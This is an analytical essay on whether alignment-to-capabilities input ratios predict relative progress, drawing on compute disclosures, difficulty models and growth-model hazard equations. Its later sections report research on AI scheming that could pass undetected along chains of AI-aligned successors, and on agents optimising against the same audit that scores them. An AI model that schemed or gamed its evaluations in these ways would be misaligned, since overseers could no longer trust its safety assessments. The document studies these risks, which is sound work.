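# Whether research input ratios predict relative progress in alignment and capabilities

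## The argument from input ratios and the steps it assumes

Alignment research is work to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Capabilities research is work to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power. The two compete for the same engineers, budgets and chips, often inside one company, and capabilities research usually gets far more of all three. This imbalance alone does not show that alignment is falling behind, although people often draw that conclusion and may be right.

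An input ratio is the amount of an input going into alignment divided by the amount going into capabilities. The inputs people usually count are researchers, money and computing power ("compute"). Published figures more often give a share of the total. If alignment gets 6 percent of the compute and capabilities work gets the rest, the ratio is 6 to 94. Many published figures also cover "safety research", a broader category that includes work against misuse and other harms.

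### What gets counted

A headcount is easy to picture, but it gives a new graduate the same weight as the best researcher in the field. A budget combines spending on salaries and chips. Compute has the advantage that outsiders might be able to check it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

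An input ratio also depends on how compute is classified. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies regularly publish a breakdown of their compute. They classify a workload as capabilities if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also makes models safer. Their sample disclosure puts 4 percent of a company's compute in other research and 64 percent in capabilities research, a ratio of 1 to 16. If 16 of those 64 points went to work that benefits both safety and capabilities, classifying them as safety would change the ratio to 20 to 48, or 1 to 2.4, for the same work. The strict rule suits Dean and Larsen's aim of stopping companies from hiding capabilities work under a safety label, but it is a poorer guide to how much alignment work a company does.

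Input ratios nearly always compare flows, which are quantities per unit of time, such as the chip-hours a field uses in a month. The safety of a powerful model depends on a stock, which is the amount accumulated by a given date, such as everything the field has learned so far. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes this distinction in an economic model of how an AI company might divide its chips. In the model, the danger at any moment depends on all the safety knowledge gathered to date, and this month's compute only adds to that stock. A field with a low ratio this year may therefore still have a large stock from earlier years, and the reverse is also possible.

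Inputs also differ from research outputs, such as papers and tools, and outputs differ from actual safety, meaning how reliably a model in use does what people intend. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts outputs. It uses a language model to sort the titles of publications from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by topic, then estimates each company's safety share over time. It cautions that an entry in a paper index is not equivalent to a post on a company's front page, and that DeepMind's share probably comes closer to the real division of researchers' time. A company can also raise its measured safety share without reassigning any researchers if it publishes its safety work and keeps its capabilities work secret.

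### A few figures for scale

A recent figure for compute comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Gan reports that safety took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of that year. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, gives the week as 13 to 20 July. It also reports that the share doubled to about 12 percent when Anthropic changed the denominator to only the AI research that relied on AI.

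In caveats that IT之家 also relays, Anthropic calls the estimate conservative because it leaves out work that advances both capability and safety, as well as a separate pool of compute that runs safety classifiers. The company adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the share does not directly measure its total safety effort. This last caveat matters because a small share of compute is weak evidence that a field lacks anything if its experiments need few chips.

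OpenAI had earlier promised a much larger number. In July 2023 it announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and pledged it 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured to date, over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that the team never received close to the promised amount and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One said the team never got a clear account of how to calculate the 20 percent. It might have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or a percent or two at first and the bulk at the end.

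The wording also based the team's compute for four years on what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Under the reading of 5 percent a year, if OpenAI's compute doubled annually, the team's share of the current total would fall from 5 percent in the first year to about 0.6 percent in the fourth, even though OpenAI had kept its promise. The episode suggests that inputs matter to research, since one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. Nobody knows how much more progress the team would have made on alignment with the missing chips.

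### The argument, premise by premise

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) comes close to stating the argument. It says that humanity is putting vast resources into making AI more powerful and far less into making it safe, estimates that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, and says that "AI safety research is lagging". As a remedy, it asks major technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use, an amount it describes as comparable to funding for capabilities.

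Written out with its missing steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Scarcity: alignment research gets far fewer people, dollars and chips than capabilities research.
2. Equal yield: a given quantity of inputs produces about as much progress in alignment as in capabilities.
3. Keeping pace: alignment has to advance in step with capability if AI is to stay acceptably safe.
4. Therefore alignment is falling behind.

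A little algebra shows how much work the middle premises do. Let A and C be the monthly inputs to alignment and to capabilities. Let a be the alignment progress that one unit of input yields, and c the capabilities progress that one unit yields. Let q be the alignment progress that each unit of capabilities progress calls for. Alignment falls behind when

aA < q × cC, which is the same as A/C < q × c/a.

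The right-hand side is a break-even ratio. If yields are equal (a = c) and alignment must match capabilities step for step (q = 1), the ratio is 1, so any field with fewer inputs than its rival is losing ground. But if a unit of input buys four times as much progress in alignment as in capabilities, and each step in capabilities calls for only a quarter of a step in alignment, the break-even ratio drops to 1/16, or 0.0625. Alignment would then just keep up with 6 percent of the compute, a ratio of 6 to 94, or about 0.064. If the yields were reversed, even a third of the budget would fall far short. These values are invented, and nobody has good measurements to replace them.

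Alignment progress and capability progress have no common scale, so "equal yield" and "in step" mean nothing until someone fixes the units. The break-even ratio does not depend on the units, because a larger unit of alignment progress lowers a and q by the same factor. The two premises do, so the argument works only if equal yield and staying in step both hold on the same scale.

Each premise raises different questions. Whether alignment inputs are scarce depends on what the usual counts leave out and on how to treat work that serves both alignment and capabilities. Whether inputs yield equal progress in both fields depends on the production function, the rule that turns research inputs into progress. Testing this premise means asking how fast returns diminish in each field, how much depends on a few exceptional people, and how much of the work must be done in sequence. Whether alignment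 must keep pace with capabilities depends on the safety requirement, the amount of alignment progress that AI of a given capability calls for, which might be fixed or might grow as AI improves. The whole inference can be checked against history by asking whether fields with more measured inputs have made more measured progress.

Besides citing the ratio, Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power will not by itself solve the safety problems, that these problems are unlikely to go away as AI gets more capable, and that some may require breakthroughs. These are claims about a and q, and they would matter even if the budgets were equal.

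### Two uses of the ratio

People also use input ratios to decide what to work on. Ryan Carey proposed a rule for researchers who worry that their safety work might speed up capabilities. He assumes that each researcher contributes some intellectual resources to safety and some to capabilities, and that things go well if everybody's combined contribution to safety exceeds their combined contribution to capabilities divided by some constant k. (In the algebra above, 1/k is the break-even ratio.) It follows that a project helps if its ratio of safety to capabilities is higher than the rest of the world's. If the world puts 3 percent of its effort into safety and the rest into capabilities, a project split evenly between the two helps, because adding one unit to each raises the ratio from 3:97 to 4:98.

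According to this argument, a project that does equal amounts of capabilities and safety work can still help, because its capabilities work displaces other people's. Suppose that dangerous AI arrives once total capabilities work reaches a certain level. A project that contributes one unit of capabilities work brings that date forward, so everyone else does one unit less before then. If the world does 3 units of safety work for every 97 units of capabilities work, everyone else also does about 0.03 units less safety work. The project adds one unit of safety work, so the total done by the deadline rises by about 0.97 units. By the same calculation, a project that is 95 percent capabilities work also helps, since its ratio of safety to capabilities work, 5 to 95, is higher than the world's 3 to 97. Readers who doubt this result have reason to examine the argument's assumptions.

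The other use concerns field-building, the effort to bring new people into alignment research. Critics worry that programmes that train newcomers for alignment work, such as MATS, also supply capabilities teams with researchers. A defender replied with a hypothetical example in which there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and the programme adds 500 people to each group. The ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1, which the defender counted as a clear improvement even though half the trainees went into capabilities. On this arithmetic, the programme would break even only if it sent ten people into capabilities for every one it sent into safety. Another participant thought the true break-even point was closer to a hundred to one.

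Both calculations treat output as proportional to input. In the field-building example, 500 more people mean 50 percent more alignment progress and 5 percent more capabilities progress. This assumes that the 1,500th alignment researcher adds as much as the first, which may not be true. In Gan's baseline, doubling the safety share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth.

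Carey's answer to this was that both fields might have diminishing returns, leaving people unsure by large factors how much of each kind of work the outcome requires. This answer still assumes a slightly weaker form of equal yield, namely that returns diminish equally in both fields. If progress in each field grows as the same power of its inputs, a threshold on relative progress is still a threshold on the input ratio. If the powers differ, a ratio that was high enough when both fields were small can be too low once both are large.

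In a forum discussion of when alignment researchers should publish, one participant made a more basic complaint, rejecting the advice to "just increase the ratio", at least on its own, because a higher ratio is not enough to avert disaster. That is correct. If the break-even ratio is 1 to 10, moving the world from 3:97 to 4:98 does not change the outcome. Carey's rule is for people who do not know where the threshold is, for whom any rise in the ratio improves the odds somewhat. A reply to Carey made the same complaint, arguing that even with a hundred safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, a hundred capabilities researchers might still cause a catastrophe before ten thousand safety researchers had a workable plan.

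The same reply objected that doing less harm than average is still doing harm. Whether that is fair depends on what would have happened without the project. If the rest of the world would have done the capabilities work anyway, with its usual mix of alignment and capabilities work, then a project with a better mix improves the outcome. If the world might have stopped or slowed down, the project's capabilities work adds to the total instead of displacing other work.

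Another reply is that a project should beat the world's mix of safety and capabilities research over the whole period up to the arrival of dangerous AI, with most weight on the futures in which the project could change the outcome. Today's 3 percent safety share may be a bad guide to that mix. Suppose that in the futures where alignment barely succeeds, the world recognizes the danger and raises the share to 20 percent. A project with 10 percent safety work would then fall short of the relevant benchmark, even though it exceeds today's share.

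The argument from input ratios assumes that units of alignment work are interchangeable and that they accumulate toward a sufficient total.

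## If alignment needs a fixed amount of work

The simplest form of that assumption treats alignment as a single problem that is solved once total effort reaches a threshold D. Nothing is safe before then, and the problem stays solved afterwards. Nobody knows how large D is. Owen Cotton-Barratt explained how to reason about such cases in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an essay for the Global Priorities Project, a group that studied how to choose between causes. His examples include fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture in number theory, and writing down a concrete description of human values. He contrasts them with giving every child a laptop, which is hard but has a cost that people can estimate fairly well.

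### From ignorance to a formula

Cotton-Barratt considers problems whose difficulty we do not know even to the nearest factor of ten. His rough test is that, for any X, we should put at most 30 percent probability on D lying between X and 10X. Our belief must therefore be spread widely on a logarithmic scale. He expects the distribution on that scale to be smooth, probably with a single peak, and approximates it as flat between two limits. This approximation is called a log-uniform distribution, and it gives every doubling of D within the range the same probability.

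A belief that is flat on the ordinary scale would be much less modest. Suppose D lies somewhere between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. Spreading belief evenly over the researcher-years puts 90 percent of it above 100,000, which is a confident claim that the problem is very hard. The log-uniform belief puts a third on each factor of ten. (That slightly exceeds Cotton-Barratt's 30 percent, but he treats the figure as adjustable.)

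Opinions about the difficulty of alignment vary about this widely. Chris Olah of Anthropic drew a scale of how hard alignment might be that includes the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP, a famous question in theoretical computer science. His colleague Evan Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the Apollo level is still very possible and that little evidence so far rules it out. He is somewhat sceptical of the P versus NP level, though he thinks the difficulty could come close to it. Turning these labels into a range for D requires estimating how much effort each one represents, which *How hard a problem is alignment* attempts.

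Let x be the smallest plausible value of D and y the largest. The chance that z units of effort are enough is the fraction of the box that lies to the left of z:

chance of success by z = log(z/x) / log(y/x).

The chance that one more unit of work brings the total up to the amount needed is the slope of this curve, 1/(z × ln(y/x)), where ln is the natural logarithm. It falls as 1/z, so the next researcher-year is worth a tenth as much after 100,000 researcher-years as after 10,000. The gain in the chance of success therefore depends on the percentage by which effort grows.

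### A worked example with a deadline

Suppose the range is 1,000 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, and 1,000 alignment researchers have ten years before dangerous AI arrives. The chance that their 10,000 researcher-years are enough is log(10)/log(1,000), or 33 percent. Each doubling adds log(2)/log(1,000), or 10 percentage points, so 20,000 researcher-years would give 43 percent and 40,000 would give 53. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (2022) proposes the same ten points per doubling as a baseline for hard problems in general.

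If faster capabilities research cuts the time available by 30 percent, the same 1,000 researchers have seven years, z falls to 7,000, and the chance drops to 28 percent. Losing 30 percent of the effort lowers the chance by the same 5 points anywhere inside the range. If half of the 10,000 researcher-years had already been completed when the deadline moved, the cut would apply only to the other half, leaving 8,500 researcher-years and a 31 percent chance.

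The formula does not include capabilities inputs. They affect the chance of solving alignment in time only by moving the deadline. If another 10,000 people joined capabilities teams and worked on products that brought dangerous AI no closer, the input ratio would fall sharply but the chance would stay at 33 percent. If both fields doubled and the deadline moved from ten years to seven, the ratio would stay the same, but z would rise to 14,000 and the chance to 38 percent.

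The ratio does determine total alignment effort under the special assumption, also used in Carey's argument, that dangerous AI arrives once capabilities researchers have done a fixed amount of work, K. C capabilities researchers take K/C years to do that work. In that time, A alignment researchers put in A × K/C researcher-years, which is the ratio A/C multiplied by K. On this assumption, the hypothetical training programme that adds 500 people to each field is worthwhile, since it raises the chance of success from 33 to 38 percent.

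Even then, the ratio is little help in predicting whether alignment will succeed. If K is 100,000 researcher-years, a ratio of 1 to 10 yields 10,000 researcher-years of alignment work and a 33 percent chance of success. If K is a million, the same ratio yields 100,000 researcher-years and a 67 percent chance. A forecaster would also need K and the range for D, and K can change, because cheaper chips can bring the date forward without extra researchers.

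People who call alignment behind often reason as though they knew D. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) applies Cotton-Barratt's formula to the familiar argument that the world is not on track to solve a problem but a focused push would solve it. If D were known to be 12,000, then 10,000 researcher-years would achieve nothing on their own, and 2,000 more would solve the problem. Under the log-uniform belief, those 2,000 raise the chance of success by less than 3 percentage points. Someone who assumed D was 100,000 would make the opposite mistake and give them no value at all.

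### What failure so far shows

If researchers would have recognised success, then not having succeeded yet means that D must be larger than z. Cotton-Barratt therefore rules out values below z and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The chance of success from one more unit becomes 1/(z × ln(y/z)). It still falls roughly as 1/z at first, but the factor 1/ln(y/z) grows as z approaches the upper limit y.

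Oddly, the chance that the next doubling of work succeeds rises as failures accumulate. It is 10 percent at the start, 15 percent after 10,000 researcher-years of failure, and 100 percent after 500,000. The chance rises because the model allows no value of D above a million, and that limit is an arbitrary choice.

A Pareto distribution has no upper limit. It describes our beliefs about D if we start with no idea of its scale and then learn that z units were not enough. The chance that D exceeds a larger amount Z is (z/Z) raised to a power α, and the chance that one more unit will be enough is α/z. The exponent α sets how fast the tail thins out. The argument does not determine α, but Cotton-Barratt suggests estimating it from a broad class of solved problems. He thinks the width of a box is easier to guess than α.

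He takes the Pareto model from *Predicting AGI* (Fallenstein and Mennen, 2013), which used it to forecast when AI researchers would have a clear path to artificial general intelligence. Fallenstein and Mennen justify the model partly by noting that a Pareto distribution results when success has a constant but unknown chance of arriving in each period. According to *New Paper*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein was a research associate, they concluded that someone with such a skewed belief should put much more weight on short-term strategies than someone whose belief follows a bell curve with the same median. For alignment, the same distribution leaves a real chance both that the answer is close and that it is hopelessly far away.

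Neither model allows for a problem that has no solution. When a reader raised this, Cotton-Barratt replied that if the problem has a probability p of being solvable, work on it is worth p times what it would be worth if success were known to be possible. The value of p should fall as failures accumulate. The table gives the chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds for the example range, the same range with a 20 percent initial chance that alignment is impossible, and a Pareto distribution with α = 0.15.

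| Researcher-years spent without success | Log-uniform | Log-uniform, 20% chance of impossibility at the start | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 8% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 30% | 17% | 10% |
| 500,000 | 100% | 29% | 10% |

The models give similar predictions early on and diverge later. If the alignment work done so far covers only a small part of the plausible range, the choice of model makes little difference, and most of the disagreement will be about where the range begins and ends.

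### When something is known about the problem

The formula assumes we don't know how hard the problem is, so any real knowledge of the problem can invalidate it. One of Cotton-Barratt's cases is a task with an unknown part and a predictable part. Suppose that any solution to alignment also needs 5,000 researcher-years of routine testing and engineering, on top of the unknown amount. With 10,000 researcher-years in total, only 5,000 go to the unknown part, and the chance of success is 23 percent. With 7,000 in total, it is 10 percent. The same 30 percent cut now lowers the chance by 13 percentage points instead of 5, so an accelerated deadline does far more harm when much of the work can't be skipped.

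The opposite case is a slow method that is sure to work, which nobody has for alignment. If researchers knew of one that took 100,000 researcher-years, all the probability they had assigned to larger amounts of work would move to 100,000, and the chance of success would jump from 67 percent to 100 percent at that point.

A comment on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* uses the COVID vaccine to show that doublings of spending are not equally valuable when everybody can see roughly how much is needed. When the virus appeared, going from $1 million to $2 million could not realistically have produced a vaccine and distributed it to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion could have.

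The post names another exception, problems that nobody knows how to attack. It quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel or teleportation because they had no way to attack them. Adding people to such a problem may do almost nothing until someone elsewhere comes up with a new idea. Another comment relays MIRI's view that nobody has a promising angle on the core of the alignment problem. If that is right, the early doublings are worth much less than 10 points each. The post's author was wary of such pessimism and thought that putting less than 3 percent on the next doubling takes fairly strong evidence that a problem is hard.

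### Why the target might be finite

The argument so far assumes that alignment needs some fixed amount of work, D. One reason to expect this is that knowledge lasts. Cotton-Barratt notes that a question can take enormous effort to answer the first time but is trivial to answer again. If someone discovers how to train a model not to deceive its users, and the method works on later models, researchers won't have to repeat that work.

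Some evidence suggests that alignment methods carry over to larger models. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The methods they found still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. That is a small step compared with the gap between today's models and a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. The study also did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

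Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist, grants that the total amount of work is finite. In *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he says he does not claim that any of the difficulties is impossible for human science, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He objects that people will have to get it right on the first critical try, using clumsy early methods. In the model's terms, D exists, but the deadline comes before that much work is done.

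The second reason is that people may not have to do all the work themselves. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for aiming at an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. A safe superintelligence would count as an alignment MVP, so building an alignment MVP cannot be harder than building a safe superintelligence, and Carlsmith expects it to be much easier. With help from such AIs, people might be able to finish the work even if they could not have finished it alone.

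If the threshold for an alignment MVP is a tenth of the threshold for superintelligence, its range runs from 100 to 100,000 researcher-years. The 10,000 researcher-years from the example then give a 67 percent chance of reaching it. This beats the original 33 percent only if the AI researchers then succeed in aligning superintelligence more than half the time. Carlsmith lists not having enough time, and not devoting enough compute, staff and money, among the ways the plan could fail even after somebody has built an alignment MVP.

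In *Alignment is not solved*, as summarised by Astral Codex Ten, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues that an AI slightly short of superintelligence could put thousands of effective researcher-years into alignment within a few months, if people can trust it. Under the formula, adding 5,000 researcher-years to 10,000 raises the chance of success from 33 to 39 percent. Raising it to 67 percent would require adding 90,000 instead. Capabilities researchers will also have the same AI labour, which they can use to bring the deadline closer.

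The study by Chen and colleagues gives some evidence of how far people can already hand the work over to AI agents. In it, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for the same tests. The agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the humans. The comparison favors the agents, because they tried about 150 methods for each problem while the humans could not revise theirs.

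A further trial came closer to Carlsmith's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet produced training data that brought the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65 percent, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. So a weaker model did much of one part of the alignment work on a stronger one. But Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only ten known failures. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have nothing to work on when a failure has no benchmark, and that failures which appear only over days of work will be slow to study.

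### Errors that pass to successors

Cotton-Barratt's update depends on people being able to tell when they have crossed the threshold. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that using AIs as alignment researchers could make this much harder. They consider a chain in which Agent N helps to align Agent N+1 and to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the estimate looks good, people deploy Agent N+1, which does the same for Agent N+2.

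The chain can fail even if no agent intends any harm. Much of the work consists of judgements that people are systematically bad at checking, such as whether test results from a weaker model apply to a stronger one. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AIs doing the research may also make mistakes no human would, or share blind spots because they were trained the same way. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each find Agent N+1 safe. The papers would be strong evidence if they were independent, but little better than a single paper if all ten relied on the same mistaken theory of how agents behave.

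Small risks add up along such a chain. If each handover independently has a 95 percent chance of being sound, the chance that ten in a row are all sound is about 60 percent. At 99 percent each, it is about 90 percent. Assuming independence is optimistic in one respect, because an agent that is subtly wrong about safety will judge its successor with the same error.

Carlsmith shares the worry about evaluation but thinks people can work around much of it. A lot of alignment research resembles ordinary science, where experiments expose bad ideas, and people have a good record of judging such work. He would automate it first, then use the results to improve how people check the more philosophical work. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that experiments correct errors only when it is safe to be wrong for a while. People might discover that an assessment was overconfident only after they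 had deployed a dangerous system. Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues can both be right about different parts of the work. If so, whether anyone can know that enough work has been done depends on the part that is hard to check.

The last systems may also need different methods from the first. Carlsmith expects superintelligence to bring challenges of its own. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he describes the central one as making sure that an AI rejects catastrophic options even though nobody can safely test whether it will. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can reliably test alignment methods only on systems weaker than themselves, and that those methods may not scale. Leike, though optimistic, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

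Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* advises handing over to AIs that are only slightly more capable than they need to be to automate safety work, which keeps the first threshold low. But it also lists aligning the next generation among the tasks those AIs must do well. If each generation needs new methods, D is only the first in a series of thresholds, and the later ones may be higher.

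## If the work needed grows with capability

Thresholds that rise with each generation of AI form a curve showing how much safety work is needed at each level of capability. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, uses such curves to reconcile two ways of talking about AI safety. Some people talk about solving alignment and picture a point after which safety needs no more resources, while others talk about a safety tax and picture a share of resources going to safety permanently.

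Each picture fits a different kind of problem. Engineers can solve a once-and-done problem and then keep applying the solution with trivial effort. Error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a garbled message, dealt with noisy signals this way, and fire-resistant materials protect much larger buildings than people first had in mind. An ongoing problem changes with the technology. Computer security work never ends, for example, because advances in computing keep giving attackers new ways in. Most problems are probably a mix of the two kinds. Error-correcting codes still make every message a little longer, and many individual security holes have clean fixes.

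Let C be the capability of a dangerous technology and S the level of safety it needs. The curve of S against C flattens for a once-and-done problem when somebody finds the solution, but keeps climbing for an ongoing problem. The unknown threshold D is the height of the flat part.

Cotton-Barratt suggests measuring both capability and safety by inputs, such as dollars or researcher-months, so that they share a common scale. C is the total investment in capabilities to date, and S is the total investment in safety needed to keep AI at that level safe. The safety tax is S divided by C. On logarithmic axes, which can show investment growing by orders of magnitude, each constant tax is a 45-degree diagonal, with higher taxes further up. If a technology's curve stays below the 10 percent diagonal, a society that always spends a tenth as much on safety as on capabilities will be safe.

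Both totals include the resources that go into applying research as well as doing it. For example, the extra computing power that a company uses to monitor its models counts towards S, so the curve for AI depends partly on how much people use it.

### The requirement in numbers

Cotton-Barratt draws his curves without numbers, but an invented example shows how much their shape matters. Suppose that 10 units of safety work are enough when C is 100, and that the requirement then grows as a power of C:

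S = 10 × (C/100)^g.

The exponent g is an elasticity. When C rises by 1 percent, S has to rise by about g percent. The table shows what happens when C has grown a hundredfold, to 10,000.

| g | Total safety work needed | Required ratio of totals | Required ratio for new spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 100% | 150% |

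All four cases start from the same ratio of 10 percent. A field that kept that ratio throughout would end up with 1,000 units of safety work, which is ten times what it needs if g is 0.5 and a tenth of what it needs if g is 1.5. A constant ratio is the right test of whether alignment is keeping up only if g is 1. The ratio can fall for years while AI gets safer if g is below 1, and it can rise while the shortfall grows if g is above 1.

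The last column converts the tax, a ratio of totals, into the ratio of current spending, which is what published figures usually give. The slope of the curve is g × S/C, so to keep up, a field that has exactly kept up so far must hold its ratio of current spending at g times its ratio of totals. If g = 1.5 and the totals are equal, it must spend three units on safety for every two on capabilities.

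Bengio and colleagues propose spending a third of AI research budgets on safety, which is a 1 to 2 ratio of safety to capabilities research if the rest all goes to capabilities. At g = 1.5, totals in that ratio would include more than enough safety research until C reached 2,500, and too little afterwards.

Because both axes measure inputs, g depends on how productive research is as well as on how hard the problem gets. Suppose each gain in capability requires only an equal gain in alignment, but capability grows as the square root of its inputs and alignment as the fourth root of its inputs. Safety inputs must then grow as the square of capabilities inputs, so g is 2. We therefore can't determine g only by observing how models behave.

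### A peak and a long-run level

A single exponent is probably too simple. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax on a typical dangerous technology to start low, since a weak technology needs little safety work, then climb to a peak and settle at a long-run level. It settles because a fully mature technology has nothing important left to discover, so the tax covers only safe operation. Before then it also covers safety research, which usually makes it higher. The tax might have several peaks, or never exceed its long-run level if researchers finish the safety research early.

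The value of g is above 1 on the way up to a peak and below 1 on the way down, so a ratio that is ample today can be far too low at the peak.

Cotton-Barratt guesses that the peak height of the safety tax matters most for whether people manage to coordinate on doing the safety work. Coordination should be fairly easy if the tax never exceeds 0.1 percent, but it would have to be very serious if safety needs a thousand times as much work as capabilities at the peak. He ranks the suddenness of the rise second. If capability advances in large jumps, almost all new work might have to go into safety for a while after each one.

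He also replaces the sharp line between safe and unsafe with contours, each showing the investment needed to keep risk below a given level. For a well-understood problem the contours lie close together, because making it safer mostly means adding redundancy. For AI they may lie far apart, in which case people who agree on the ratio can still disagree widely about the danger.

### Hazard in models of economic growth

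Some economists model the danger as a hazard that depends on both sides, as Gan does for AI. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, divides the economy into a sector that makes consumption goods and a sector that makes safety goods, which range from pollution control to AI safety. With Y for total consumption, H for total safety goods and δ for a constant, the hazard of an existential catastrophe is

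hazard = δ × Y^ε × H^(−β).

A 1 percent rise in consumption raises the hazard by about ε percent, and a 1 percent rise in safety goods lowers it by about β percent.

In Aschenbrenner's model, if a fixed share of scientists and workers goes into safety, both sectors grow at the same rate in the long run, so whether the hazard rises or falls depends only on the exponents. If ε is smaller than β, the hazard falls exponentially towards zero and humanity may survive indefinitely. If ε is larger, the hazard grows without limit. If the two are equal, the hazard settles at a constant level. A larger share lowers that level, but the risk still accumulates over time. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand.

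To hold the hazard steady, safety goods must grow in proportion to consumption raised to the power ε/β, an exponent that corresponds to g. Aschenbrenner's illustrative values of ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3 give an exponent of 1.33. With these values, if consumption and safety goods both grow a hundredfold, the hazard rises by 58 percent. Preventing that rise would require safety goods to grow 464-fold.

Aschenbrenner thinks ε probably exceeds β because technological risk seems to have grown over the past century, even though the share of output spent on safety has apparently risen from almost nothing. Under his equation, that can only happen if ε is larger. But he found no good data on safety spending, and his evidence for the rise in risk is the Doomsday Clock, which reflects a panel's judgement. Much of the rise also came from nuclear weapons, and one invention is a poor basis for estimating the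 exponent of a smooth relationship.

If the exponent ε/β is too high, no policy can contain the hazard, even one that puts nearly everybody to work on safety. This is because safety technology in the model can improve only as fast as population growth and the returns to research allow. With a range of values from earlier work on growth, Aschenbrenner's condition puts the limit on ε/β somewhere between 1.5 and 3. Below the limit, a society can contain the hazard by moving more and more of its people into safety.

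Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, a rewritten version of the paper, use a simpler equation:

hazard = δ × A^α × x^β.

Here A is the level of technology, which sets the most that society could consume, and x is the fraction of that maximum it does consume, giving up the rest for safety. Since α is positive, the hazard rises with technology if x stays fixed, so society must keep lowering x to hold the hazard steady. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, rather than deriving it, to grant that technology has made the world more dangerous so far. With their illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 2, a society that starts out consuming everything it can must cut x to a tenth to hold the hazard steady while technology improves a hundredfold. It still consumes ten times as much as before.

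They find that a rational planner would eventually make such sacrifices, because people value safety more as they get richer. The hazard first rises and then falls, but it falls fast enough to leave a chance of long-term survival only if extra consumption loses its value quickly. In a forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a participant quotes Carl Shulman's objection that the original paper treats safety policy as one collective decision by the whole world. This is good reason to doubt that competing companies and countries would accept a rising tax, though it does not affect the calculation of how large the tax has to be.

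The results also depend on the hazard equation, which *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* calls "a vast simplification". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) tries two gentler forms. In one, each tenfold rise in consumption adds the same amount of hazard, and in the other, the hazard never passes a fixed ceiling. If safety goods reduced these hazards the way Aschenbrenner assumes, the share needed to hold them steady would eventually shrink towards zero.

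*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models AI that speeds up its own development, and the results depend on exponents in much the same way. The model includes a race between oversight and capability in which oversight gets a fixed share of effort. The exponents determine how the ratio of oversight to capability behaves in the long run, and the share affects the outcome only if the exponents exactly balance.

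However, a fixed share may take a very long time to fail. In the invented example, a safety share five times as large is enough until C is 25 times as large if g is 1.5, or almost ten million times as large if g is 1.1. Someone who knows only that g is above 1 therefore cannot tell whether a fixed share will fail within a few years or last for as long as it matters.

### Whether each stage costs more than the last

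Carlsmith compares a capability frontier, the most capable AI that anyone has built, with a safety range, the capabilities that people know how to develop safely. Danger begins when the frontier moves outside the range. In an essay on restraining AI development, Carlsmith argues that people need enough time at each stage to make the next stage's AIs safe, even if AIs do most of the alignment work. This need may last a long time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that catastrophic risks could arise at many stages, including long after AI first matches the best human experts at every kind of thinking.

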